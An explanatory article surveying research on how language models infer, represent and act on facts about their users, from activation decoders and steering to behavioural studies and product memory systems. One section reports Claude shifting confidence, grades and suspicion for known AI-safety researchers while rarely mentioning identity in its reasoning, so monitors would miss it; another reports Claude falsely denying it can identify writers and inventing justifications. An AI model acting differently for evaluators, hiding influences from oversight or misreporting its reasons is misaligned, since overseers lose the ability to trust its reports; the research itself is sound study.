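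A decoder is itself a neural network, so it is hard to check why it gives a particular answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) restricted what the decoder receives. A first component reduces the activations for each token to 16 active "concepts" from a list of 32,768, and only these reach the decoder. They fine-tuned the decoder on 78 of the 80 attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. Given enough training text, it did about as well as a decoder without the restriction.

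Researchers can look up which concepts were active when the decoder gave its answer. In one example, the hidden instructions stated that the user had "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The active concepts included the names Jeff and Luis. If the automatically written descriptions of these concepts are right, the model represented this user partly through an association with men's names, which is looser than a record that lists the user's gender as "male".

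### When the reading changes but the reply does not

To test whether they could control what the model represented about its user, Choi and colleagues chose a new value for an attribute, such as Lebanon for a user the model took to be Swiss. Another model wrote ten questions and answers that fitted the new value. The researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give those answers. They then put the edited activations back into the original model and looked at how it replied.

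One study compared a decoder that reads one middle layer of the model with a decoder that reads every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading. However, edits made with the all-layer decoder changed the model's replies for most pairs of values. After edits made with the single-layer decoder, that decoder reported the new value, but the model largely behaved as before.

The most likely explanation is that the model holds the same information in many places. When it generates each token of a reply, it can retrieve information from earlier tokens at every layer. Suppose a user mentions eating kimchi stew every morning. An edit at layer 15 doesn't change what the lower layers computed about that sentence, so the model can still use that information in its reply. One layer may therefore be enough to read an attribute but not to change it. For the same reason, "the model's representation of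 the user's country" may not refer to a single item that someone could find and replace.

However, covering every layer was not enough to improve steering either. Choi and colleagues built another decoder that reads the keys and values at each layer, the numbers through which tokens retrieve information from one another. It read attributes about as well as the others but steered no better than the single-layer decoder. Decoders trained on an older, more general set of questions read users' self-descriptions almost perfectly but were worse at steering. One possible reason is that adjusting activations to get the desired output from a decoder can exploit the decoder's weaknesses without changing the information the model uses.

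### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues used one training method, Belief Self-Distillation, to both read and change what a model represents about its user. The method searches for a short list of numbers that lets a model answer as it would after reading a conversation, without having seen that conversation. They chose 13 attributes, including gender, continent, income and the user's trust in AI, but not age. They applied the method separately to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

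1. They give the model a conversation c and ask multiple-choice questions about the user. To cancel out any preference for a particular wording or letter, they vary both and average the results. This gives a probability for each value of attribute a, written b_a(c).
2. They run the model on the conversation alone and save its activations h at one layer, at the last token. In Llama these are 4,096 numbers.
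3. A trainable matrix A compresses them into a *user vector* of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
4. A second copy of the model receives only the question, without the conversation. A trainable matrix B turns the user vector back into a change in activations, which they add at the same layer: h′ = h + Bv, where h now stands for the second copy's activations.
5. The second copy answers with probabilities b̂_a(c). Training adjusts A and B to bring these closer to b_a(c), and leaves the language model unchanged.

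The quantity that training minimises is the average, over conversations and attributes, of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two sets of probabilities:

L = E[ D( b_a(c) ‖ b̂_a(c) ) ], where D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the model that read the conversation assigns a probability of 0.8 to "university" and 0.2 to "school", and the copy assigns 0.5 to each. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The divergence would be zero if the copy also assigned 0.8 and 0.2. Since the copy has no other access to the conversation, anything specific it gets right about the user must have come through the 128 numbers.

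To change a belief, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average user vector for one value, such as "male", from the average for another, such as "female", and added the difference to the activations through B. They tested 86 pairs of values with 50 items each and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answers changed to the target. For comparison, they steered with the same kind of difference computed from raw activations, and with random directions.

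| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector did best in every model, though its advantage over raw activations was much smaller in Qwen. Part of the advantage is unsurprising, because A and B were trained for their effect on answers to this kind of multiple-choice question, while the raw directions weren't optimised at all. Open-ended requests provide better evidence that the vector represents the user. Writing in a different user vector changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but Holmov and colleagues only give examples and don't report how often this happened.

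Steering one attribute in Llama also changed its answers about the other twelve, 37% of the time on average. Some of this may be reasonable. Someone who learns that a user is at school rather than university should probably lower their estimate of the user's income. But changing a user's gender should have little effect on the model's guess about which continent they live on. We can't tell from an average whether the model is updating related beliefs sensibly or the edit is disturbing everything at once. To find out, we would have to compare each side effect with what the model infers when a conversation actually contains the new information.

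Probes trained on explicit statements do badly on natural conversations. The one for Llama fell from 0.99 to 0.43, where chance is about 0.34. A probe that Holmov and colleagues trained on the model's own answers about natural conversations scored 0.70 on those conversations and 0.72 on explicit statements. They conclude that a model can represent stated and inferred attributes quite differently. Some of the drop may also come from a difference in labels, because the correct label is what the user stated in the explicit data but what the model answered in the natural data. The explicit statements also came from a small set of fixed phrasings.

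The method also bears on whether knowledge of the user carries over when a product switches models during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin argued that a new model cannot use the previous model's stored vectors. Holmov and colleagues found that a single rotation and change of scale could partly translate user vectors from one model to another. In conversations where two models had inferred different things about the user, the second model's probe recovered the first model's inference from the translated vector 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation. They did not test whether the second model's replies changed. Even so, a product could in principle pass on some of what one model had inferred without putting it into words.

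Holmov and colleagues also found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on what it has inferred about the user's intentions.

### Which layers carry a cue from the user's words to the reply

Both Transluce's decoders and the user vectors depend on asking about the user, at least in training. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, started instead from a request that users ordinarily make. In their conversations, a user never states a race, gender or age but drops hints, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and then asks for five film recommendations. Each conversation has a neutral counterpart with the same structure and no hints.

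To find the layers that matter, they used *activation patching*, which has three runs. The model processes the conversation with hints, then the neutral one, and then the neutral one again, but with the activations of one layer at the last token copied from the run with hints. If the copied activations make the model's next word resemble the one it would have chosen after the hints, that layer can carry their effect. The score for a layer is roughly

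1 − (distance from patched output to hinted output) / (distance from neutral output to hinted output)

If the neutral output is 0.40 away from the hinted one, and patching reduces the distance to 0.10, the layer scores 0.75. A score of 1 means that patching this layer alone reproduces the effect of the hints on the next word.

Yan and colleagues found that, in the ten highest-scoring layers, how far the hints moved the activations predicted how far they moved the recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. The relationship depended heavily on the kind of hint. Hints that the user was a child changed the recommendations in all five models tested, and the correlations with how far the film descriptions had shifted ranged from 0.39 to 0.71. For hints of adolescence, the correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3-8B and below 0.1 in Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. A method that detects the effect of hints about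 childhood may therefore do poorly with adolescent users.

They then tried to remove the effect by finding the average direction in which a kind of hint moved the activations and reducing the activations along it. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the share of films associated with a race by up to 13 percentage points, while a random direction made almost no difference. It often worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes backfired. At a strength of 1, the edit deletes the component along the direction. At 5, the highest strength they used, it reverses the component and makes it four times as large, which can counteract a hint without erasing what the model computed from it.

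The edits were also rarely precise. Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and attribute in conversations that hinted at two of the user's attributes. Recommendations associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven combinations, but those associated with the other attribute stayed the same in only three of the seven. The clearest success was in Mistral-7B, where editing the gender direction cut gendered recommendations by 17 percentage points and left those associated with race almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, recommendations associated with race and age fell together.

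Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models infer who the user is. A user who has been talking about playground games may get children's films because the model takes the user for a child or because it is staying on topic, and the experiments would come out the same either way. This is Viegas's question again, and changing the activations doesn't answer it by itself, since they carry the topic as well as anything the model has concluded about the user. One could test this by varying who the hint is about. If a teacher mentions the same playground games and then asks for something to watch alone, a model that represents its user should recommend films for adults.

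### Tracing an inference to single neurons

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B contains thousands of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace a model's output back to the neurons that contributed most to it. These neurons and the connections between them form a *circuit*. In their test of user modelling, a user describes lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox. The researchers write the start of the infobox, up to the gender field, and the model fills in "Male".

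Arora and colleagues found neurons whose contribution differed sharply between genders. One neuron in layer 24 contributed more in every example where the model wrote "Male" than in any other example, and one in layer 18 separated non-binary users from others almost as cleanly. It is less certain what these neurons represent. An automatic description of the layer-24 neuron mentions gender markers. The model has 32 layers, so a neuron this close to the output may help write the word "Male" without affecting any other judgement about the user. One test would be to suppress the neuron and see whether the model's advice on clothes changes. The researchers describe their data as contrived, because an infobox forces the model to state a gender. They also report that the model doesn't keep its inferences at a fixed token position, so there is no single place in the text to read them.

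Choi and colleagues edited circuits of this kind, selecting 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea out of roughly 460,000 in the model. When they amplified the France neurons for a user who had described eating kimchi stew, the model became more likely to give France as the user's country. Both the single-layer and the all-layer decoder tracked these changes closely, although neither had trained on edited neurons. The single-layer decoder can therefore detect a real change in the model's assumptions about its user, so its trouble with steering seems to come from the edits people derive from it rather than from its decoding.

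### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Research on how models store facts gives reasons to be cautious about concluding from these results that the user model is in layer 15, or in a particular set of neurons. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied facts about the world in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. To find where the model stored a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, they scrambled its representation of the name "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" very improbable. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers whose restoration made "Seattle" probable again were the apparent location of the fact.

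They then rewrote 652 facts by editing the model's weights at various layers. Knowing where a fact seemed to be located barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed, although edits should work best there if facts have locations. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's apparent location raised this to 94.8%. Editing certain early and middle layers worked well even for facts that seemed to be somewhere else.

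Their result concerns weights, whereas a user model exists only in activations. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found much the same problem with activations. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and had made its answers more truthful by editing those heads' activations. With that simple kind of edit, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and nearly as well as retraining the attention layers throughout the model. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that single head was enough, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes.

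By this standard, the 78% for Llama is weak evidence about where the model stores its beliefs about the user. Holmov and colleagues trained their edit, and a trained edit might have worked at many other layers. It beat a random way of writing the same user vector into the same layer in 85 of 86 pairs for Llama, but because the layer was the same, this shows only that training helped. The failure of Choi and colleagues' single-layer edits is equally weak evidence that the middle layer lacks the information, since their decoder read it well there.

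A trained edit also leaves it unclear whether the model normally uses what the researchers changed. Training can find a change in activations that produces the desired answers through a process the model never uses in ordinary conversation. Activation patching has less of this problem because it copies activations from the same model's processing of a real prompt. Yan and colleagues' patching experiments are therefore better evidence of ordinary use than the flip rates are, even though they concern only the next word and can't separate the user from the topic.

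Researchers could also use patching on the lease question. They would run the model once with a stored note that the user is in the final year of school, and once with a note that the user is a 25-year-old nurse. They would then copy the activations over the words of the question from the nurse run into the school run. If the model then explained how to sign the lease without mentioning age, the copied activations would have overridden the school note, which would still be in the context. The same edit should also change the model's advice about buying alcohol, but not which country's law it describes. At the next message, the harness would supply the school note again, and the model would go back to treating the user as 17 or 18 unless the researchers repeated the edit.

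## Behavioural studies: what models infer about users, act on and say

Outside researchers cannot edit the activations of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, so they study these models by changing the context and recording the output. Such experiments can test whether a model infers a fact about its user, whether it acts on that fact, and whether it reports it.

A model can have some of these abilities without the others. Suppose the user with the lease mentions revising for exams. The chat model might infer that the user is at school and explain that a parent may have to co-sign, but answer "I have no idea" when the user asks how old it thinks they are. Or it might guess the user's age well when asked, even though the guess played no part in its earlier advice.

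### Inferring facts from what a user writes

Language models could infer personal facts from ordinary writing well before the current generation. Staab and colleagues showed this with Reddit posts in 2023 and found that larger models did it better. In 2024 another team gave GPT-3.5-turbo about 300 words from each of 300 dating profiles. It was right about the writer's gender 86% of the time and about college education 79% of the time. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 50% and 56%. The model did much worse on age, correctly judging whether a writer was over 30 only 66% of the time. The probabilities it gave for age were no more accurate than assigning every writer the overall proportion of people over 30.

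A chat model can also learn about a user by asking. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o play users with hidden preferences who answered questions but volunteered nothing. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini began with general questions and learned that the user avoided spicy food on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regional dishes and festivals first, and learned this on its fifth. Across all tasks, including a game of 20 Questions, the four small models tested succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time. In the restaurant task, success required an answer that respected the preferences, so a low score could mean that the model never asked about them or that it ignored what it learned.

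### Naming the writer

Current models can sometimes name a writer as well as infer their attributes. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised who wrote them. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% when the account had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year.

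These names can only come from the weights, which contain far more about some people than others. Before showing a model any text, the researchers asked it to rate its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the conference reviews by people it had rated 0, and 76% of those by people it had rated 3.

Part of the skill of identifying a paper's authors is knowing who works on what. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five keywords about each of 34 new research papers and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when it had the title and abstract instead of the keywords. When it had the full text and was asked directly who wrote the paper, it succeeded for 76%. Because the question also changed, the gap between 53% and 76% does not measure the effect of writing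 style alone.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, with memory off, and being named as the author. A friend got the same result on his own computer, which makes a leak from her account unlikely. When she tried messages by a friend with little public writing, Claude guessed wrong, but two of its guesses were people from the same private chat group. Piper concluded that Claude knows whom it is talking to after a few exchanges. But she had asked it to name the author each time, so her tests show only that it can sometimes identify a writer on request. Fable 5.2's results also depended on how much it reasoned. For Reddit accounts that it rated only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. A model answering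 an ordinary question, such as one about pasta, might never reason about who wrote it.

### The user awareness experiments

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when its context identifies the user but the task doesn't involve identity. The study mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When someone logs in with an Anthropic account, Claude Code puts the account's email address into the context. It can also keep memory files about the user, and the working folder may carry the user's name.

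The researchers invented sessions for 280 identities, in four groups of 70:

- famous people in AI, with many safety researchers among them
- unknown people in AI, who had the same employers as the famous ones but invented names
- famous people outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- members of the general population, also invented

For each identity, the context included an email address and a short memory index, MEMORY.md, with the person's name and professional background. The index pointed to a separate identity file, which Claude never opened.

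As a first check, the researchers had users ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about them. When the context included a name and background, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users. The main experiment gave every identity the same items, about 100 per task. Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Sonnet 5 did the rest. The table shows the difference between the averages for famous AI people and the general population.

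| Task | What Claude had to do | Average shift for famous AI people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own behaviour | Choose an action in a dilemma, then state its confidence that it would really act that way | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimating its ability | State its chance of solving a very hard exam question | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grading | Score an assistant's answer from 1 to 10 | −0.11 points |
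| Borderline requests | Respond to a request that might be harmful | Similar rate of refusals |

Claude also reasoned more often for these users, by 4 percentage points when it stated its confidence about the dilemmas and by 10 on borderline requests. Its behaviour shifted in the same direction, but less, for unknown people with the same employers.

A few names account for much of the effect. Claude's confidence about the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. This change is modest, but it is nearly eight standard deviations from the general-population average because Claude treats ordinary users almost identically. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, and the share of trials in which it reasoned was 25 percentage points higher for her. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion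 rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. On the borderline requests, Claude reasoned 51% of the time for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared with 19% for the general population. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the top ten in an overall ranking of shifts. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment.

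The researchers then compared 24 models from six families, replacing Claude Code with a short hidden instruction that named the user. They used Askell and two invented people, each of whom appeared once with an Anthropic address and once with a Gmail address. With Askell, 22 of the 24 models showed lower confidence than with the Gmail users, and 21 or 22 gave lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the answer. After a correction for the number of models, the drop in confidence was significant in 16 models and the drop in grades in 13 or 12, again depending on the presentation. No model showed a significant shift the other way.

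The individuals who produce the largest shifts differ between models. When Zhong and colleagues ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, an open model from China, the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift, and Askell ranked 45th. The second largest shift came from "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research, so a large shift doesn't require a famous name, and some places in the ranking may be due to chance.

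### Which component had the knowledge

Askell was not the user in any of these sessions. If only truths can be known, Claude did not know that it was talking to her. At most it falsely believed so, as it might if a colleague had borrowed her laptop. But the same inputs would have been accurate if she had been the user, so the experiments can still help locate the information.

| Component | What it contributed | Evidence |
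|---|---|---|
| Harness | The account's email address | The address alone produced the same general pattern |
| Memory index | The name and professional background | Both were in the context in the main experiment |
| Separate identity file | Nothing | Claude never opened it |
| Weights | What the person is known for | Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts |

No single component had all the information. The harness passes on an address but nothing about what its owner has published. That information comes from the weights, which cannot identify who has logged in. The two are combined only in the activations, like the school note and pupils' ages in the lease example. Unlike in that example, nobody needs to have written the relevant fact in any record about the user.

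The exact address may matter too. Suspicion of Askell's requests fell by 11 points when the context contained an address she had published, and by 3.3 points when it contained one the researchers had constructed from her name and employer. Her published address may have appeared in training data. However, Zhong and colleagues estimate that one user's suspicion score varies randomly by about 2.8 points, so part of the difference between the two drops could be noise.

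A user who deleted the memory files would still be identifiable from the login. An investigator who found the unopened identity file on the computer could easily mistake it for the cause of the shifts.

### Names as surface cues, and role-play

A name might change Claude's answers even if Claude doesn't treat it as the user's name. Askell's name probably appears in training text near careful discussions of how AI systems behave, so its presence alone could make Claude more likely to give lower confidence estimates. The experiments change the name by changing the user, so they cannot rule this out. A further test could keep an ordinary user logged in and name Askell as a colleague who wrote one of the project's files. If Claude's confidence fell just as far, the shift would have little to do with the user.

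The results for borderline requests are harder to explain this way, because suspicion is a judgment about the person asking, and it fell for one well-known name in AI and rose for another. Still, a name that often appears in heated criticism of AI companies could make a guarded reply more likely by association.

Claude may instead be role-playing, writing an assistant character who speaks more modestly to an expert, as a novelist would. That would count against attributing a belief to the model, but the model would still be adapting its behaviour to whoever it takes the user to be, so it would still have user awareness in the engineers' sense.

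Another problem is that most of the measured behaviour is itself a kind of report. In two of the four tasks, Claude states a number about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on nine public benchmarks, found that language models describe themselves in generic terms. Claude might therefore state a lower confidence to Askell but act in the dilemma as it would for anyone else. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly did not measure performance on important tasks. They also dropped some tasks that had shown no effect in a pilot, so the results do not indicate how common such shifts are across everything Claude does.

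### 118 mentions in 14,066 trials

Claude almost never mentioned who the user was in its written reasoning, so someone monitoring that reasoning would have missed nearly all of the shifts. Zhong and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, search for any mention of the user's identity, and it found mentions in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The search covered both the identities with the largest shifts and those with the smallest.

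In trials where Claude wrote out its reasoning, the share in which it considered the user's identity must be at least somewhat higher than 0.84%. The researchers counted trials without written reasoning as containing no mention, and for the Sonnet models they could read only summaries.

A better test is to switch the reasoning off. When the researchers did this for the dilemmas, the average shift for famous AI people was 80% to 83% as large as before, and the shift for Askell was about the same size. Most of the effect on confidence therefore doesn't depend on the model first writing something like "this is an alignment researcher, so I should be careful".

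Other information about a user does seem to work through reasoning steps. In a separate experiment, the context described 32 invented employees of leading AI companies as people who evaluate the alignment of AI models. Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points, and for some of these identities its reasoning mentioned the user in up to a quarter of responses. With reasoning off, its confidence fell by 1.7 points. A job description and a recognised name can produce similar behaviour in different ways, and only the job description's influence is easy to see in the reasoning.

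Newer models also tend to mention the user's identity less often in their reasoning. In the 24-model comparison, GLM-4.6 mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

### Inferences that leave the advice unchanged

A model may also infer something about a user without acting on it. In an informal test of three frontier models, one invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When the tester afterwards asked about their existing incomes, it estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Claude Opus 5 showed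 the same pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure but pointed to Aspen and boarding school as clues.

Because the question about income came last, Gemini may have formed its estimate only then. It may also have been right to ignore the difference, since a fair salary depends more on the job than on the applicant's wealth. In the same tests, the models adapted their recommendations of books and holidays. A cheerful request with an emoji led to more romance novels, and a blunt one to more science fiction and thrillers. The tester suspects that training discourages models from using such guesses when doing so would look like discrimination, but permits it when it would look like good service. If so, a test that used only salary questions would wrongly suggest that the models had inferred nothing.

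Emojis have a measurable effect inside small models as well. The tests that added "five-star" or "cheapest" to messages used 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature, which in some pairs was an emoji. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding one emoji changed the probe's reading of the user's gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. However, the probe defaulted strongly to male, and gave even "as a mum of three" only about a 50% chance of coming from a woman. Because the probe handles such an explicit statement so badly, its readings are a poor guide to what the model would conclude about any user.

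In one example, where a user asked how to stay calm on a turbulent flight, an emoji made the reply more reassuring. Steering the activations back towards "male" removed the change even though the emoji was still there. This suggests that more than the emoji was involved, but it is a single example, and steering may have altered the tone directly.

### An age the model encodes but does not report

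An experimenter also tested whether Llama-3.2-3B could report a user's age group, using 600 of the role-played conversations from the founding probe study. Each user in them is a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. Probes read the age group accurately from the middle layers onwards, but when asked directly for the group, the model answered "child" for the great majority of users, whatever their true group. It also did badly when it had to answer with a code word, a random six-character string assigned to each age group.

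The experimenter concluded that the model had the information but could not retrieve it. The method weakens that conclusion, because "child" came first in the list of options and the experimenter counted only the first group each reply named. A reply that merely repeated the list would have counted as "child". The probes' success is also ambiguous. Garg's word counts work just as well on these conversations, so the model may not have drawn any conclusion about age that it could report.

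Steering the activations towards the correct group improved both the direct answers and the code words. But the experimenter had to know the correct group to choose the direction, so steering may have supplied the answer rather than given the model access to its own earlier inference. A better control would give the model conversations in which users state their age. If it still answered "child", the problem would be in how it handles the question.

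The experimenter also wrote conversations in which a different person takes over. When a child announced that his mother was taking the keyboard, the probe's reading changed at once. Without an announcement, the change took up to two exchanges on average. If the reading reflects a user model, a chat model could adjust within minutes to the 19-year-old who borrows the family account, while the memory store kept supplying the younger sibling's school note.

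### Writing the user's next message

These experiments all concern facts about a user. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, ran a test that bears on whether a model has the concept of a user at all. They let a model answer a question, added the marker that opens a user's turn, and had the same model continue the text. A model that anticipates how people react should write something a reader of that answer might write, such as "The concise version is too long."

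In one study, 11 open models wrote user messages, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each message responded to the conversation. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they rarely wrote messages that responded to the conversation. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 42% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, but no model in the family wrote a fitting user message after more than 1% of those problems.

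The models failed in different ways. The Qwen models usually repeated the original question word for word. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly restated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often began planning a reply as though it were still the assistant.

New problems made up less than 2% of the messages in every family, so they explain few of the failures. The judge would have counted a new problem as a failure, even though someone who has received a correct answer to a maths problem may have no reason to react to it, and may leave or paste in the next one.

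The results also depended heavily on the conditions. When Qwen3.5-27B sampled tokens according to their probabilities, its share of fitting messages on the maths problems rose from 0% to 22%. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's share rose from 1% to 55%, with messages such as "Complete your answer." Qwen3.5-27B's share stayed at zero. Many models could therefore produce fitting messages, even where these were not the most probable continuation.

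Training is a likely explanation. If developers train a model mostly on single questions with single answers, a user's turn will nearly always contain a new question, and the model will learn to write one. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that this is part of what they measure. They also trained Qwen3.5-2B on longer conversations, adjusting it only on the assistant's turns. On an instruction-following test, the share of fitting user messages it wrote rose from 1% to 48%, but its accuracy in maths fell from 63% to 40%. Reinforcement learning raised the share to 10% without that drop in accuracy.

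Failure on this test is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept of a user, because the model might represent its reader well while writing a reply and still be poor at writing the reader's lines. Shekkizhar and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a model produces and what it represents. Success is not decisive either, because a model can write a convincing user as it would any other character. The result for cut-off answers is more informative, because a user line like "Complete your answer." depends on what the reader has and has not received.

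### What a model's silence can mean

When a model says it doesn't know who the user is, it may be right. *Claude knows who you are*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to know nothing about the post's author in one private chat, and named the author in another after reading two newly written paragraphs. These results are compatible, because the first chat contained no writing sample. But Claude also tended to insist, falsely, that it couldn't identify anyone by style. Readers who tried the same test had mixed results, and one of them thought the successes depended more on subject matter than on style.

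The follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused far more often and never identified the author. Some readers suspected Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, while others thought the model had become worse at several things. One well-known writer found that Opus 4.8 named him from one of his texts but later failed on another after four rounds of persuasion. For him, at least, the refusals and failures did not mean that the weights lacked the information.

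The harness can also lead a model to give no answer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 who wrote each of 1,258 Reddit comments, once through Claude Code and once through the programming interface. It gave no answer for 323 comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the programming interface. In an early run, Claude Code had also quoted the account holder's email address when asked about a text that person had written. The researchers then moved nearly all their tests to the programming interface, so that the model would have to rely on the text.

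If developers penalise a model during training for mentioning something in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out but still act on it. Nobody has shown that this explains why newer models rarely mention their users.

A model's explanations can also mislead by including reasons that did not influence its answer. Claude named Piper as the author of a film review and justified this partly by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film. Piper doubts that claim and thinks Claude invented such reasons afterwards.

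A model's silence about a user is better evidence of ignorance when the same model, with the same harness and instructions, answers in comparable cases. With the same prompt, Fable 5.2 named most of the reviewers it knew well but none of those it had rated as unfamiliar, so a general refusal or a badly worded question can't explain the failures. One could test the chat model in the lease example the same way. If it says it cannot tell how old the user is, the experimenter can add a note giving the age and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model is probably following a rule against discussing age, and its first answer was no evidence about what it had inferred.

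## Deployed products: what each component stores and what removing it shows

A tester can also run this kind of test in reverse, deleting a note about a user's age rather than adding one, and see whether the assistant still acts on the user's age. If it does, the product must have the fact somewhere else or be able to infer it again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each keep facts about users in several places, with different rules for deletion.

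### ChatGPT's memory, advertising and age prediction

ChatGPT's memory controls differ in what they erase. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the source in place. "Delete and turn off memory" erases the remembered information but not the chats it came from. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new remembered information from those chats if the user later turns memory back on. Deleting a single saved memory also leaves any mention of the fact in past conversations, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

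ChatGPT's advertising system is the clearest documented case of a component with information the chat model lacks. OpenAI began testing ads on its Free and Go plans in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems, and by default the chat model can't access the ads that appear below its replies. The ads system can use the current conversation and, if the user allows personalised ads, past chats, memory and a history of the ads the user has viewed, hidden or clicked. These ad interactions don't enter ChatGPT's memory, so the chat model could keep recommending running shoes to a user who has hidden every ad for them.

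Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which their products might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains that an auction then weighs each ad's relevance and the advertiser's bid. Almost all the information flows from the conversation to the ads system, except when the user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shares that ad with the chat model.

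Users can stop the ads system from using past chats and memory, but some remembered facts may still reach it because personalised ads can also draw on the current conversation, including replies that ChatGPT has personalised. If the chat model mentions the user's dog because of a saved note, the ads system could presumably use that detail from the reply. Clearing the ads data deletes the ad history and the list of topics the system uses, but not the chats.

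OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, so the age classifier in the lease example could also control whether the user sees advertising. The age category must also affect ChatGPT's replies, because OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. The harness might give the chat model this information by adding a line about the user's age to the context, or it might apply different instructions or filters without mentioning age. OpenAI's help pages do not specify which.

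Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can have it verified, if verification is available to them. OpenAI then stops running predictions on the account, but receives better evidence of the user's age, either a date of birth or an age estimate, from Persona, the company that does the check. Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days.

### Claude's topic files and Gemini's insights

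Claude used to summarise a user's conversations once a day. It now writes short files on individual topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can read, edit and delete each file. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud.

Paying users also have a separate tool that searches past chats. By default, Claude's memory leaves out sensitive topics such as health and religion, and it never stores immigration status or government ID numbers. But these exclusions apply to memory, so a search might still turn up an old conversation about a diagnosis.

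Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memory entries Claude made from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. When memory relied on daily summaries, deleting a chat did remove its content from memory, as an earlier version of the page explains. Users can switch memory off before starting a chat so that nothing from it enters the topic files, but the chat stays in their history, and Claude can still find it when searching from another conversation.

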